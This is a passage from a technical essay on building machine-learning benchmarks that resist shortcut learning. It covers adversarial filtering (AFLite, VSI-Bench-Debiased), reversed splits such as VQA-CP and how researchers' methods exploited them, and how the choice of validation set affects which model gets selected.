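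The classifier that defined the hard subset scores 0% on it, because the subset contains only items that classifier got wrong. Random guessing would score about 33%. The same thing happens to the 100 or so "never" claims in a random half of the invented dataset. A rule that answers "false" gets the 80 false claims right, so the filter deletes them and keeps the 20 true ones, and "never" now always goes with "true". Balancing would have deleted only 60 of the false claims, leaving 20 true and 20 false.

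### Filtering in rounds

A builder can avoid overshooting by deleting a few items at a time and checking the rest again. AFLite, an algorithm that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for building a commonsense benchmark, works this way. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI in these steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a random 10% of the training data and set those items aside. Use the model to turn every other item into an embedding.
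2. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 randomly chosen items and use it to label the rest. Repeat this 64 times with new random choices.
3. Score each item by the share of correct predictions it received from classifiers that had not trained on it.
4. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

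The filter needs more than one pass because each deletion changes how predictable the remaining items are. As false "never" claims are removed, the word becomes a weaker clue that a claim is false, so the next round's classifiers give the remaining false "never" claims lower predictability scores. If a round deletes too many of them, the true "never" claims become predictable, and the next round can delete some of those. Deleting smaller batches leaves "never" more evenly split between true and false claims when the filter stops.

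Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a single filtering pass that kept the same number of items. The language model RoBERTa scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after AFLite. The single pass also used one model instead of 64 classifiers per round, so repeated filtering may not explain the whole difference.

Another test of AFLite used artificial data with a planted shortcut. The two classes formed concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but 75% of the points had extra features that revealed the class. Where the circles were farthest apart, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A nonlinear classifier, which could learn the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so the filter had disabled the shortcut and left most of the task intact. But where the circles were closest together, the nonlinear classifier's accuracy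 fell 13 points.

On SNLI, AFLite cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on a random 92,000 items gave 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains only about four of those 30 points. The rest of the drop doesn't measure how much shortcuts had inflated the score, because AFLite's classifiers use the premise as well as the hypothesis, and the filter removes any item they classify easily, including items they get right without a shortcut.

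Iterative Bias Pruning, which Brown and colleagues adapted from AFLite, ranks questions by their bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test. These scores come from models that never see the image or video. The builder deletes the highest-scoring batch, rescores the remaining questions and repeats until reaching a fixed limit on deletions or until no question scores above a threshold.

### The VSI-Bench pilot

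Brown and colleagues made their released set, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters instead of this loop. Each type of question had its own filter, based only on statistics of the answers. The filter for object sizes used how close the answer was to the average for that kind of object. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can give a good answer without watching the video. The filters deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

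Brown and colleagues then compared scores with and without the video for LLaVA-Video-7B, the model they had fine-tuned on questions made from VSI-Bench's templates:

| | Original, with video | Original, without | Gap | Filtered, with video | Filtered, without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
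| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 | +17.4 | +11.7 | +5.7 |

Filtering lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 12.7 points without the video and by 8.4 points with it, so the gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether deleting any 54% of the questions would also widen the gap, Brown and colleagues deleted that share at random ten times. The gap averaged 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the widening depends on which questions the filters deleted.

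The result varies by model. The gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning, and by 2.2 points for InternVL3-9B. It changed by less than one point for four other models, including LLaVA-Video-7B before fine-tuning. Cambrian-S and the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B initially had the highest scores without the video, so those scores could fall the most.

Filtering also made the fine-tuning gain depend more on the video. On the original benchmark, fine-tuning helped almost as much without the video as with it. On the filtered set, it added 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without. Because the gain without the video is still large, many of the remaining questions must be answerable from learned patterns.

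Since the scores are averages over questions, the table implies that, on the questions the filters deleted, fine-tuning added about 23 points with the video and about 25 without it. These gains give no sign that the model learned to use the video better on those questions.

Other researchers now cite scores on the filtered set as evidence that their models do not depend on shortcuts. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models scored 6.3 points lower on VSI-Bench-Debiased than on VSI-Bench, and interprets the modest drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. But the seven models that Brown and colleagues tested lost between 2.1 and 8.4 points when given the video, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which already had a low score on VSI-Bench, also lost 6.3. A drop of this size could have many explanations, and testing the models without the video would be more informative.

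Comparing gains is more informative than comparing drops, but a gain that remains after filtering can still be partly specific to the benchmark. *SpatialDuet* (Tran Thanh, 2026) combined two spatial models and gained 6.87 points over one of them, Cambrian-S-3B, on a held-out half of VSI-Bench. The gain was about as large on the filtered questions, but 1.57 points of the original gain came from rescaling numerical answers by factors fitted to other VSI-Bench questions.

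Filtering also does not fix faults in the questions that remain. *ReVSI* (2026) rebuilt the benchmark and found that models fine-tuned for spatial reasoning no longer showed large, consistent gains over their base models. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that two such models, SpaceR-7B and ViLaSR-7B, gained 14.2 and 12.7 points on VSI-Bench but that performance fell by up to 7.7 points on other spatial benchmarks. Neither result shows how much of LLaVA-Video-7B's 17.4-point gain would carry over to other benchmarks, but both are reasons not to treat that gain as a general improvement.

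### Automatic pruning and the MMMU control

Iterative Bias Pruning was less effective than the hand-written filters. Brown and colleagues ran it separately within each question type and deleted 54% of VSI-Bench. This widened the fine-tuned model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 for random deletion. When they grouped questions only as multiple-choice or numerical, the method deleted 19.5% of the benchmark and left the gap at 12.4.

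The average bias score of the remaining questions still fell steadily as that second version deleted more. This is weak evidence of success, since deleting the highest-scoring questions tends to lower the average whatever the scores measure. A builder needs a measure that was not used to choose the deletions, such as the gap for a separate model.

Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little that a model could learn from the other questions. They deleted 100 of the 900 validation questions, and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap between scores with and without the image rose from 6.7 to 7.5. In 1,000 random deletions of 100 questions, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so pruning did no better than random deletion. This is the expected result if MMMU has few learnable patterns. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where filtering did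 affect other models, so LLaVA-OneVision-7B may be a poor model for detecting the effect of filtering.

### What else the filter removes

Filtering changes the mix of questions in a benchmark. The hand-written filters deleted 85.7% of VSI-Bench's medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The medium questions shrank from 7.4% of the benchmark to 2.3%, while the easy ones grew from 4.2% to 9.0%. A model's average score can therefore change just because the mix of questions is different. For this reason, Brown and colleagues present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate benchmark, not a replacement.

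The change in the mix of question types does not explain the whole effect of filtering. One version of Iterative Bias Pruning kept the mix constant by deleting the same share of each type, and the gap still widened to 14.1. Benchmark builders can do the same, or report a score for each type.

**Removing items can create new patterns.** Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial questions about video, removed questions that a model could answer from the text. On two task types in the finished benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 9.5% and 10.0% without the video, far below the 25% expected from guessing. In the surviving questions, the option that sounds most plausible is usually wrong.

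A model could exploit this by avoiding the plausible option. If it ruled out GPT-5.4's choice and guessed among the other three, it would score about 30%. The advantage is small, but a model trained on similar questions might learn a stronger version of the rule. Scoring the questions again after each batch reduces the risk, and a fresh audit of the final set can detect what remains. The auditor should look for scores above chance and scores well below it. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, but they recommend rerunning it on any refined version.

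**Filtering also removes items that are valid but easy.** An item that tests whether a dog is an animal is valid even if the word "animal" gives away the entailment label. Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing phrases across labels partly for this reason. In SNLI, AFLite deleted an item whose premise describes a man smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles." It kept an item whose premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and whose hypothesis is "A man giving a speech", which is labelled neutral although many readers would call it entailment.

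Filtering can raise the share of doubtful labels in a test set. If 3% of the labels are wrong, and the filter deletes 80% of the correctly labelled items but none of the mislabelled ones, the share of wrong labels rises to 13%. On SNLI, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering with AFLite.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered the validation sets of SNLI and MNLI with 18 different models. They also found that the stronger the filter model, the less the original annotators had agreed about the surviving items. They could not tell whether those items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Benchmark builders can have people relabel the surviving items, and can publish an unfiltered test set beside the filtered one. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) presents a dataset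 of moral judgements with both a normal test set and a hard, filtered one.

Losing easy items matters less when a benchmark is meant to test vision, because a question that anyone could answer without the image does not measure vision, even if it is otherwise sound. Removing these questions does reduce coverage, however. *DatBench* (2026) found that models could answer over 70% of the items in its "General" category without the image.

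### The choice of filter model

Brown and colleagues used a language model to delete 200 VSI-Bench questions and a random forest to delete 1,000, but only 68 questions were on both lists. Two random lists of those lengths would share about 39. Replacing one language model with another of similar size changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions.

The filter model's instructions also affect which questions it catches. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that GPT-5.1 was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when they omitted the image without saying so. A filter that asks for guesses will therefore miss some questions that the model can answer from the text.

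Builders often use several models so that the result depends less on any one of them. *MMGist* (2026), for example, checked existing benchmarks with five text-only models from different providers. Builders must then decide how many correct answers justify removing an item. If five models guessed independently on a sound question with four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time, so removing every item that any model gets right would delete most of a sound benchmark. *DatBench* applies this strict rule only to open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is very unlikely.

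Filtering a test set with a model can also unfairly lower that model's rank. Phang and colleagues found that nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when they filtered the test set with a copy of the same pretrained model, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Part of this instability was probably noise, because the strongest filter left no model above 45% on MNLI, and small differences then decided the ranking.

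Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, explains why a model's own vote cannot help its score. Suppose a panel of eight models attempts each question, and the builder keeps the questions that fewer than four answer correctly. A given model's vote matters only if exactly three of the others answer correctly. In that case, the builder deletes the question if the model gets it right and keeps it if the model gets it wrong.

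Li measured this penalty using stored results from many models. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a panel member lost 4.07 points when the panel had eight members and 0.39 when it had 96. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64.

Filtering lowered scores less for models that were not on the panel but came from the same family as a panel member. Li compared panels in which four of the eight members came from one model family with panels that had only one member from that family. On the questions kept by the panels with four, the family's other models scored 0.66 points lower relative to similar models from unaffected families. Six of the seven families showed a detectable loss, and none lost more than one point, so the effect would matter only when comparing models with close scores.

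The effect may have been larger in MMLU-Pro, which started from MMLU and deleted questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Four of the eight were from the Llama 2 family. Li found 36 pairs of models whose order on the remaining questions was reliably the reverse of their order on all the questions, and in every pair the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2. However, a later review also removed questions, and Li could not separate the review's effects from those of the eight-model filter.

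All these panels voted on complete questions to make a benchmark harder. In a shortcut filter, a model votes without the image and is then scored with it, so its own vote no longer necessarily penalizes it. Li tested the closest case to this by having models vote on answers to one style of prompt and scoring them on another, and the penalty was about a third as large.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, raises the opposite concern, that models used to build a test may have an advantage on it. It compared 15 models from the five families used for filtering with three from other families. Two of the five families had notably higher scores, but both were already known for strong safety training, so the comparison cannot show whether filtering helped them.

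Li recommends that benchmark builders name the models on the panel and their model families, publish the voting rule, and keep each model's answer to every item. Anyone comparing models on the benchmark can then report results for the panel models and other models from the same families separately from the rest.

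## Reversing the link between phrase and answer in the test set

A reversed test set keeps the give-away phrase but pairs it with the opposite answer from the one in training. In the invented dataset, a builder could put the 160 false "never" claims in the training set and the 40 true ones in the test set. A model that has learned to answer "false" to every "never" claim then gets all 40 wrong, whereas on a balanced test set it would get half of the "never" claims right. Reversal therefore exposes reliance on a phrase more clearly than balancing does, and nobody has to write new items. But it creates a new shortcut, because a model that answers "true" to every "never" claim gets all 40 right without using the rest of the claim.

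Researchers have documented both effects on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The letters stand for "visual question answering under changing priors".

### Building VQA-CP

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, observed that systems often answered "2" to any question starting with "how many" and "white" to any starting with "what color is". They built VQA-CP by dividing existing datasets again. Version 2 uses the training and validation sets of VQA 2.0:

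1. Pool all the items.
2. Group them by question type (the opening words) and answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into a different group.
3. Put one group in the test set, and list the words in its question type and answer that no training group contains yet.
4. Find the unassigned group that covers the most words on the list, and put it in the training set.
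5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put the remaining groups in the training set.

This is a grouped split whose key is the combination of phrase and answer. The opening words still occur in both the training and test sets, but with different answers. In version 1, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

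Step 4 keeps the test fair, since a model can hardly answer "black" if it has never seen the word. In version 2, 99.01% of the words in the test questions also occur in the training questions, not counting common words such as "is" and "the". The 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers.

### What the drops measure

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each system twice, once on the ordinary split of VQA 2.0 and once on VQA-CP. The systems are long obsolete:

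| System | VQA 2.0 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% | 19.36% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.01% | 15.95% | 35.09% |
| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% | 38.94% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% | 38.35% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% | 41.01% |

SAN lost 27 points and MCB lost 23. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on the ordinary split but 2.5 points lower on VQA-CP, and their order also switched on version 1. Someone choosing between the two by their ordinary scores would have picked the model that did worse when the answers changed.

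On yes/no questions, every system scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. This can happen on a reversed test set because a system that follows the training pattern is wrong more often than one that guesses. The rule in the top row should score zero, since no combination of question type and answer occurs in both the training and test sets. It scores slightly higher because the people who answered the questions sometimes disagreed, and the scoring can give credit for more than one answer.

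SAN's drop on VQA-CP shows how far the model relies on a strong shortcut when its training data contains one. It does not show how many of SAN's 52 points on VQA 2.0 came from shortcuts, because VQA-CP changes the training data as well as the test data. The paired images in VQA 2.0 keep "yes" and "no" about equally likely. VQA-CP breaks up these pairs, so its training set contains a much stronger shortcut than the original did. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal benchmarks, therefore goes too far in stating that drops on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning".

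### Scoring well by exploiting the reversal

Over the next two years, researchers proposed many methods to make models rely less on the question, and the best published score on VQA-CP v2 rose to 52%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argued that three common practices had made these gains untrustworthy.

Most methods depended on knowing how Agrawal and colleagues built the split. For a given question type, answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa. Pushing a model away from the common training answer will therefore raise the model's score, even if it gets no better at using the image. Some methods even used the question-type labels that defined the groups.

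Developers also selected models on the test set, because VQA-CP has no official validation set. A developer could therefore exploit the reversal without intending to, by keeping the settings and checkpoints that scored best on the test set.

Finally, developers checked that their methods still worked on ordinary questions, but they first retrained the model on VQA 2.0, so they tested a different copy from the one scored on the reversed test set. Answers in VQA 2.0 are more evenly balanced, so a method that avoids common answers does little harm there.

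To show how much these practices could inflate a score, Teney and colleagues built several methods that nobody would want to use. They also held out 8,000 items from the VQA-CP training set, which let them test the same trained model on questions with the original answer pattern:

| Method | Test set, yes/no | Test set, all | Held-out training items, all | VQA 2.0 after retraining, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
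| Guess by training frequency | 25.87% | 10.44% | 37.62% | 31.98% |
| Guess by inverted training frequency | 83.25% | 31.81% | 24.35% | 27.52% |
| Standard model | 42.98% | 38.82% | 64.73% | 59.93% |
| Standard model, top answer masked | 82.44% | 40.61% | 30.90% | 31.84% |
| Standard model, random-image training | 83.89% | 55.37% | 54.24% | 57.24% |

**Inverted guessing** uses only the question type and ignores the image and the rest of the question. It counts how often each answer follows each of 65 question types in training, then guesses each answer in proportion to one divided by its count. If "yes" makes up 90% of the training answers for a question type and "no" makes up 10%, the inverted weights are 1/90 and 1/10, so the method guesses "no" 90% of the time. With only two answers, inversion swaps their shares. This suits VQA-CP, because when the "yes" group for a question type is in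 the training set and the "no" group is in the test set, "no" is nearly always right at test time. The few "no" answers in training probably come from annotators who disagreed with the majority.

The method scored 83.25% on yes/no questions, while the best published method in the comparison scored 72.78%. It also beat every published method on questions with numeric answers. On all other questions it scored 0.02%, because there are too many possible answers to guess from.

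Masking always discards a trained model's first choice. On a yes/no question, this usually leaves the opposite answer. The standard model tends to give the answer that was common in training, which the reversal has made wrong, so its second choice is usually right. Accuracy on these questions rose from 42.98% to 82.44%. The two figures add up to more than 100% partly because both answers earn credit on some questions. Teney and colleagues also reported each method at its best checkpoint on the test set, so the figures may come from different checkpoints.

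On the held-out training items, the model's first choice is usually right and masking discards it, so overall accuracy fell from 64.73% to 30.90%. Someone who saw only the test set would have concluded that masking had slightly improved the model, because its overall score there rose by 1.8 points.

**Random-image training** is closer to the published methods. It shows the model each training question a second time with an unrelated image and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high score, since that image offers no evidence for the answer. At the strength that worked best on the test set, this method scored 55.37%, above all the published results in the comparison. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points on the held-out training items but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA 2.0, so the usual check would have missed about three quarters of the drop.

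### Whether the remedies are enough

Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful. They recommended testing the same trained model on held-out training items and on the reversed test set, and drawing conclusions only from questions whose answers are not yes, no or a number. They also asked researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods, to average results over several runs when gains are small, and to check that a method's effect grows as the method is applied more strongly. For future benchmarks, they suggested using several test sets with different kinds and degrees of change.

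Their supplementary results show that the first two recommendations stop inverted guessing and masking from working. When they trained and tested only on the remaining questions, inverted guessing scored 0.06%, and masking cut the standard model's score from 45.96% to 22.87%. The gain from random-image training shrank from 16.6 points to 2.0, and the remaining gain came with a loss of 2.3 points on held-out training items.

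A method that improves accuracy on both the reversed questions and the held-out training items is more convincing, because avoiding common training answers should lower accuracy on the held-out items. One earlier method, gradient supervision, gained about 1.4 points on each. Another, unshuffling, gained 4.7 points on the reversed questions and lost 0.8 on the held-out items, which looks worthwhile for anyone who expects the answer pattern to change.

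However, the recommendations include no way to choose the strength of random-image training without looking at reversed data. The 2.0-point gain comes from the strength that did best on the test set. On the held-out training items, the best strength was zero, so a developer who selected by those items alone would have switched the method off and reported no gain.

Restricting the questions also does not remove shortcuts that VQA-CP never reversed. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier built from simple rules that link words in the question and objects in the image to an answer. It scored between 22% and 23% on VQA-CP, well above the 8.76% from always giving the most common answer to each question type, so some patterns from training evidently still work on the test set.

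### Replacements that leave the training data alone

Three later benchmarks test on exceptions to the training patterns without making those patterns artificially strong.

**GQA-OOD** tests models on questions with rare answers. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues built it from GQA, a dataset of automatically generated questions about real images (*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, 2020). They grouped GQA's validation and test questions by type and subject, so questions about the colour of roses are in a different group from questions about the colour of violets. They kept the groups in which some answers were much more common than others, and counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. For example, if the answers to 100 questions about roses are "red" 70 times, "white" 20 times, "yellow" 6 times and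 "blue" 4 times, the average is 25 and the cut-off is 30, so every answer except "red" is rare.

In GQA-OOD, the same answer can be common in one group of questions and rare in another, which makes it harder to score well by inverting one general pattern. Its validation set also includes questions with rare answers, but its test set has only 1,063 such questions.

A rare answer might be harder for reasons other than the shortcut. Kervadec and colleagues tested this with a model given a perfect list of the objects in each image instead of the image itself. Its accuracy barely depended on how rare the answer was. Rare answers are therefore not much harder once a model knows what is in the image. Ordinary models may fall back on common answers when they fail to recognise the objects.

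**VQA-CE** tests models on exceptions to rules that combine question words with objects in the image. Dancette and colleagues searched the VQA 2.0 training set for such rules and found about 1.12 million, roughly 90% of which involve both the question and the image. One rule answers "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training items it matched, but it fails on a photograph that contains a racket when the question is about the soccer field in the background. VQA-CE consists of the 63,298 validation items for which every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Like a filtered test set, it can evaluate models trained on the ordinary data.

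**VQA-VS** has nine test sets, each made of exceptions to a different kind of shortcut based on question types, keywords, objects or combinations of these. In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) chose the exceptions much as GQA-OOD does and added validation and test sets from the same distribution as the training data.

All three groups tested versions of Learned-Mixin, a leading method on VQA-CP. During training, it combines the main model with predictions based on the question type, so the main model has less reason to learn what the question type already predicts. Each group added it to the same standard model:

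| Test set | Standard model | With Learned-Mixin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 (Dancette and colleagues' run) | 39.7% | 52.1% | +12.3 |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | 42.1% | 32.2% | −9.9 |
| VQA-CE | 33.9% | 34.3% | +0.4 |
| VQA-VS, average of nine test sets | 46.8% | 45.9% | −1.0 |

The 12-point gain on VQA-CP did not carry over to any of the other benchmarks. On VQA-VS, Learned-Mixin raised scores on three of the nine test sets, by less than one point each, and lowered the score on ordinary questions from 65.2% to 56.9%.

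The comparison is a little unfair to Learned-Mixin. Teney and colleagues pointed out that such methods help less when the training answers are more balanced, and the models tested on VQA-CE were trained on VQA 2.0, which has more balanced answers. The small gain on VQA-CE shows that a user with ordinary training data has little reason to adopt Learned-Mixin, but it does not prove that the method fails to counter a strong shortcut.

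Si and colleagues also measured how much model selection matters. They compared the standard model with SSL, a method that had raised its VQA-CP score from 41.6% to 57.6%. SSL was 0.2 points ahead on average when they selected checkpoints on the nine test sets, but 1.2 points behind when they selected on the ordinary validation set.

Using several test sets does not guarantee that they reveal shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, studied models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text. They ranked the models by how much accuracy each lost on items where known shortcuts did not work, then compared this ranking with those from other datasets. On their measure of agreement, identical rankings get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. Agreement was 0.70 for an ordinary validation set from the training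 distribution, 0.76 for the average of five outside datasets, and only 0.09 for Natural Questions, one of the five.

They found part of the explanation by training new models on the outside datasets. Many of these models relied on the same shortcuts, so shortcuts can still raise scores on a test set from a different source. The nine sets in VQA-VS avoid this problem for the shortcuts they target because Si and colleagues deliberately chose the exceptions. Builders who use an existing dataset as an extra test should first count the known shortcut patterns in it.

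### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP to compare training methods. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in visual question answering models, and also reports results on the ordinary datasets.

In *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, Zhao and Jiang (2026) test a new method on both versions and on GQA-OOD. They observe that recent methods aimed at visual bias owe their overall gains to counting questions. In the VQA-CP v2 training set, "2" is a much more common answer than "1", and the models they examined answered "2" to most counting questions in the test set. Six years earlier, Teney and colleagues had advised researchers to leave out counting, among other categories, because a method can gain on counting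 questions by avoiding the common answer.

VQA-CP is less useful for judging a finished model, because its test set reverses the pattern in its training set, and a model that never trained on that set has no such pattern to unlearn. Pretraining can also expose a model to what the split was meant to withhold. For this reason, Dancette and colleagues did not run the pretrained model ViLBERT on VQA-CP. Zhao and Jiang limit their study to models trained on biased data because they expect large-scale pretraining to reduce the problem.

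Newer benchmarks for finished models therefore tend to change the input instead of the training data. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) cites a medical dataset split in the style of VQA-CP, but its own tests give models different combinations of the answer choices, the question and the image. *VTK-Bench* (2026) lists VQA-CP as an earlier test of reliance on language, alongside VLind-Bench, which checks a model's common-sense knowledge and perception before testing for that reliance. Benchmark builders can still reverse a pattern for a finished model by putting the pattern in a prompt's worked examples. In the betting task described earlier, winning matched the right answer in the examples but not in the scored items.

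### Training on the rule and testing on the exceptions

VQA-CP needed a known list of question types, but in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) proposed bias-amplified splits, which reverse shortcuts that nobody has named. They argue that balancing or filtering the training data leaves subtle shortcuts in place and makes them harder to study. They instead strengthen the shortcuts in the training data and test whether a model can overcome them.

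They tried three ways of finding the exceptions. One picks items that a model finds hard to learn, and another picks items that a partial-input baseline finds hard. The version that lowered scores most uses clusters:

1. Fine-tune a model on the full training set and use it to turn each item into an embedding.
2. Gather the training items into ten clusters of similar items.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster, and remove the training items with any other label.
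4. Match each test item to the cluster of its nearest training item, and keep it only if its label differs from that cluster's most common one.

In two of their four datasets, step 3 would have removed more than 40% of the training items, so in those two they treated only the rarest label in each cluster as the exception.

The table shows the accuracy of RoBERTa on MNLI, the inference dataset, and on QQP, in which a model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing:

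| Training data | MNLI, all items | MNLI, exceptions | QQP, all items | QQP, exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 90.4% | 71.9% | 92.0% | 73.5% |
| Random subset of the same size as the amplified set | 90.3% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 71.8% |
| Amplified set, without exceptions | 88.4% | 50.5% | 88.3% | 31.3% |

(The bottom row's figures for all items are averages over the three ways of finding exceptions.)

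This design separates two effects that VQA-CP mixes. The test items stay the same down each column, so the fall from 71.9% to 50.5% on MNLI comes from the change in training data. The random subset rules out the smaller training set as the cause. The cause of the fall from 90.4% to 71.9% in the top row is less certain, since exceptions may also be harder or more often mislabelled. A mislabelled item is likely to be among items with its true label, so it looks like an exception.

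Putting 20% of the exceptions back into the training set closed about half of the gap. Two existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts gained less than two points on either dataset when the training set contained no exceptions. Such a split is therefore a severe test, and the score depends heavily on how thoroughly the builder removes the exceptions, although real training data usually contains some.

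Bias-amplified splits also share the weakness that Teney and colleagues found in VQA-CP. QQP has only two labels, so reversing every answer from the model that scored 31.3% would raise its score to 68.7%, close to the 73.5% that RoBERTa reached with the full training set. The same reversal would lower the score on all items from about 88% to 12%, so a builder should publish an ordinary test set alongside the exceptions and require results from the same trained model on both.

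The test sets can be very small, because their size depends on how many exceptions the dataset contains. The cluster method kept 2,044 of MNLI's 9,815 validation items and 637 of the 5,000 in WANLI, another inference dataset. A score near 50% on 637 items has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the set cannot distinguish two models that differ by less than that. Larson and Shah designed their minority-grow method to fix this by adding the most similar remaining items until the test set reaches the desired size. Some added items may follow the cluster's usual label, so a larger test set gives a more precise score but a weaker reversal.

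## Choosing a validation set and limiting what it reveals

When a test set differs from the training data, the developer has to decide which of the two the validation set should resemble, because selecting models by validation score favours those that use a shortcut if the shortcut works on the validation set. Each validation score also reveals a little about the items used to compute it, so the benchmark's builder has to decide how often developers may request scores and how much each response reveals.

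### Where to draw the validation set

The table compares three invented models on claims that contain "never", 80% of which are false in the training data. It shows each model's accuracy on the false claims and on the true ones, and the score each model would get on three validation sets made only of "never" claims.

| Model | False claims | True claims | Validation like training (80% false) | Balanced validation | Reversed validation (all true) |
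|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "never" | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Treats "never" as a sign of "false" | 95% | 60% | 88% | 77.5% | 60% |
| Treats "never" as a sign of "true" | 40% | 95% | 51% | 67.5% | 95% |

If a developer selects a model using a validation set that has the same pattern as the training data, they will choose one that treats "never" as a sign of "false". That model's score on a balanced or reversed test set is a fair estimate of the performance a developer would get without knowing that the pattern will change. But the score can understate how well the training method works, because training may have produced a better model that the developer discarded.

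In an extreme case from *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to say whether the sum of five whole numbers is odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. It always gave the right answer in their validation set and never did in a second set. When the shortcut held for 70% or 90% of the training items, one-layer models averaged between 90% and 100% on the validation set and between 1% and 20% on the second set. A model that had learned to add would also score 100% on the validation set, so a high score there doesn't show whether a model adds or uses the shortcut.

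The same problem affects the choice of checkpoint. With one training setting, 21 of 30 two-layer models reached 100% on the second set at some point, but 15 of them later went back to relying on the shortcut. A developer who had only the validation set would not know which checkpoint to keep.

**A validation set that resembles the test set** selects the model best suited to the test distribution. If the test set reverses a shortcut from training, so that "never" now signals "true" instead of "false", validation selects a model that has picked up the new association, even though it is no better at reading claims than the others. The test score then shows what a developer can achieve with labelled examples of the new pattern, not whether a method copes with a change nobody described in advance. On VQA-CP, methods were tuned to the particular test items. Using separate items for validation prevents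 this, but developers can still exploit the reversal.

A builder can draw the validation set from a third distribution, so that it differs from the training data in one way and the test set differs in another. For example, the builder can hold out one group of sources for validation and reverse a phrase in the test set. The test score then comes closest to measuring how a method handles an unforeseen change. But the shortcut still has to fail on the validation set, and Štefánik and colleagues found that datasets from other sources often encourage the same shortcuts.

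**Validation on several distributions.** The developer should choose a rule for combining the scores before seeing them. Picking the model with the highest worst-case score selects the one that ignores "never", whose lowest score is 85%, compared with 60% and 51% for the others. An average is less safe because it can hide a bad result on one set if most of the other sets share the shortcut. A model picked by its worst-case score has been chosen for steady performance across the changes in the validation sets, and its test score may be a poor guide to its performance under a different change.

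### How much the selection rule matters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared selection rules for image classifiers. The classifiers learned from several sources of images, called domains, and then faced a new one. Each rule chose among different settings of the same training method:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of every training domain, pools those parts and picks the model that scores best on them.
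- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains a model several times with the same settings, each time omitting one training domain and scoring the model on it. The settings with the best average win, and the developer retrains with them on all the training domains.
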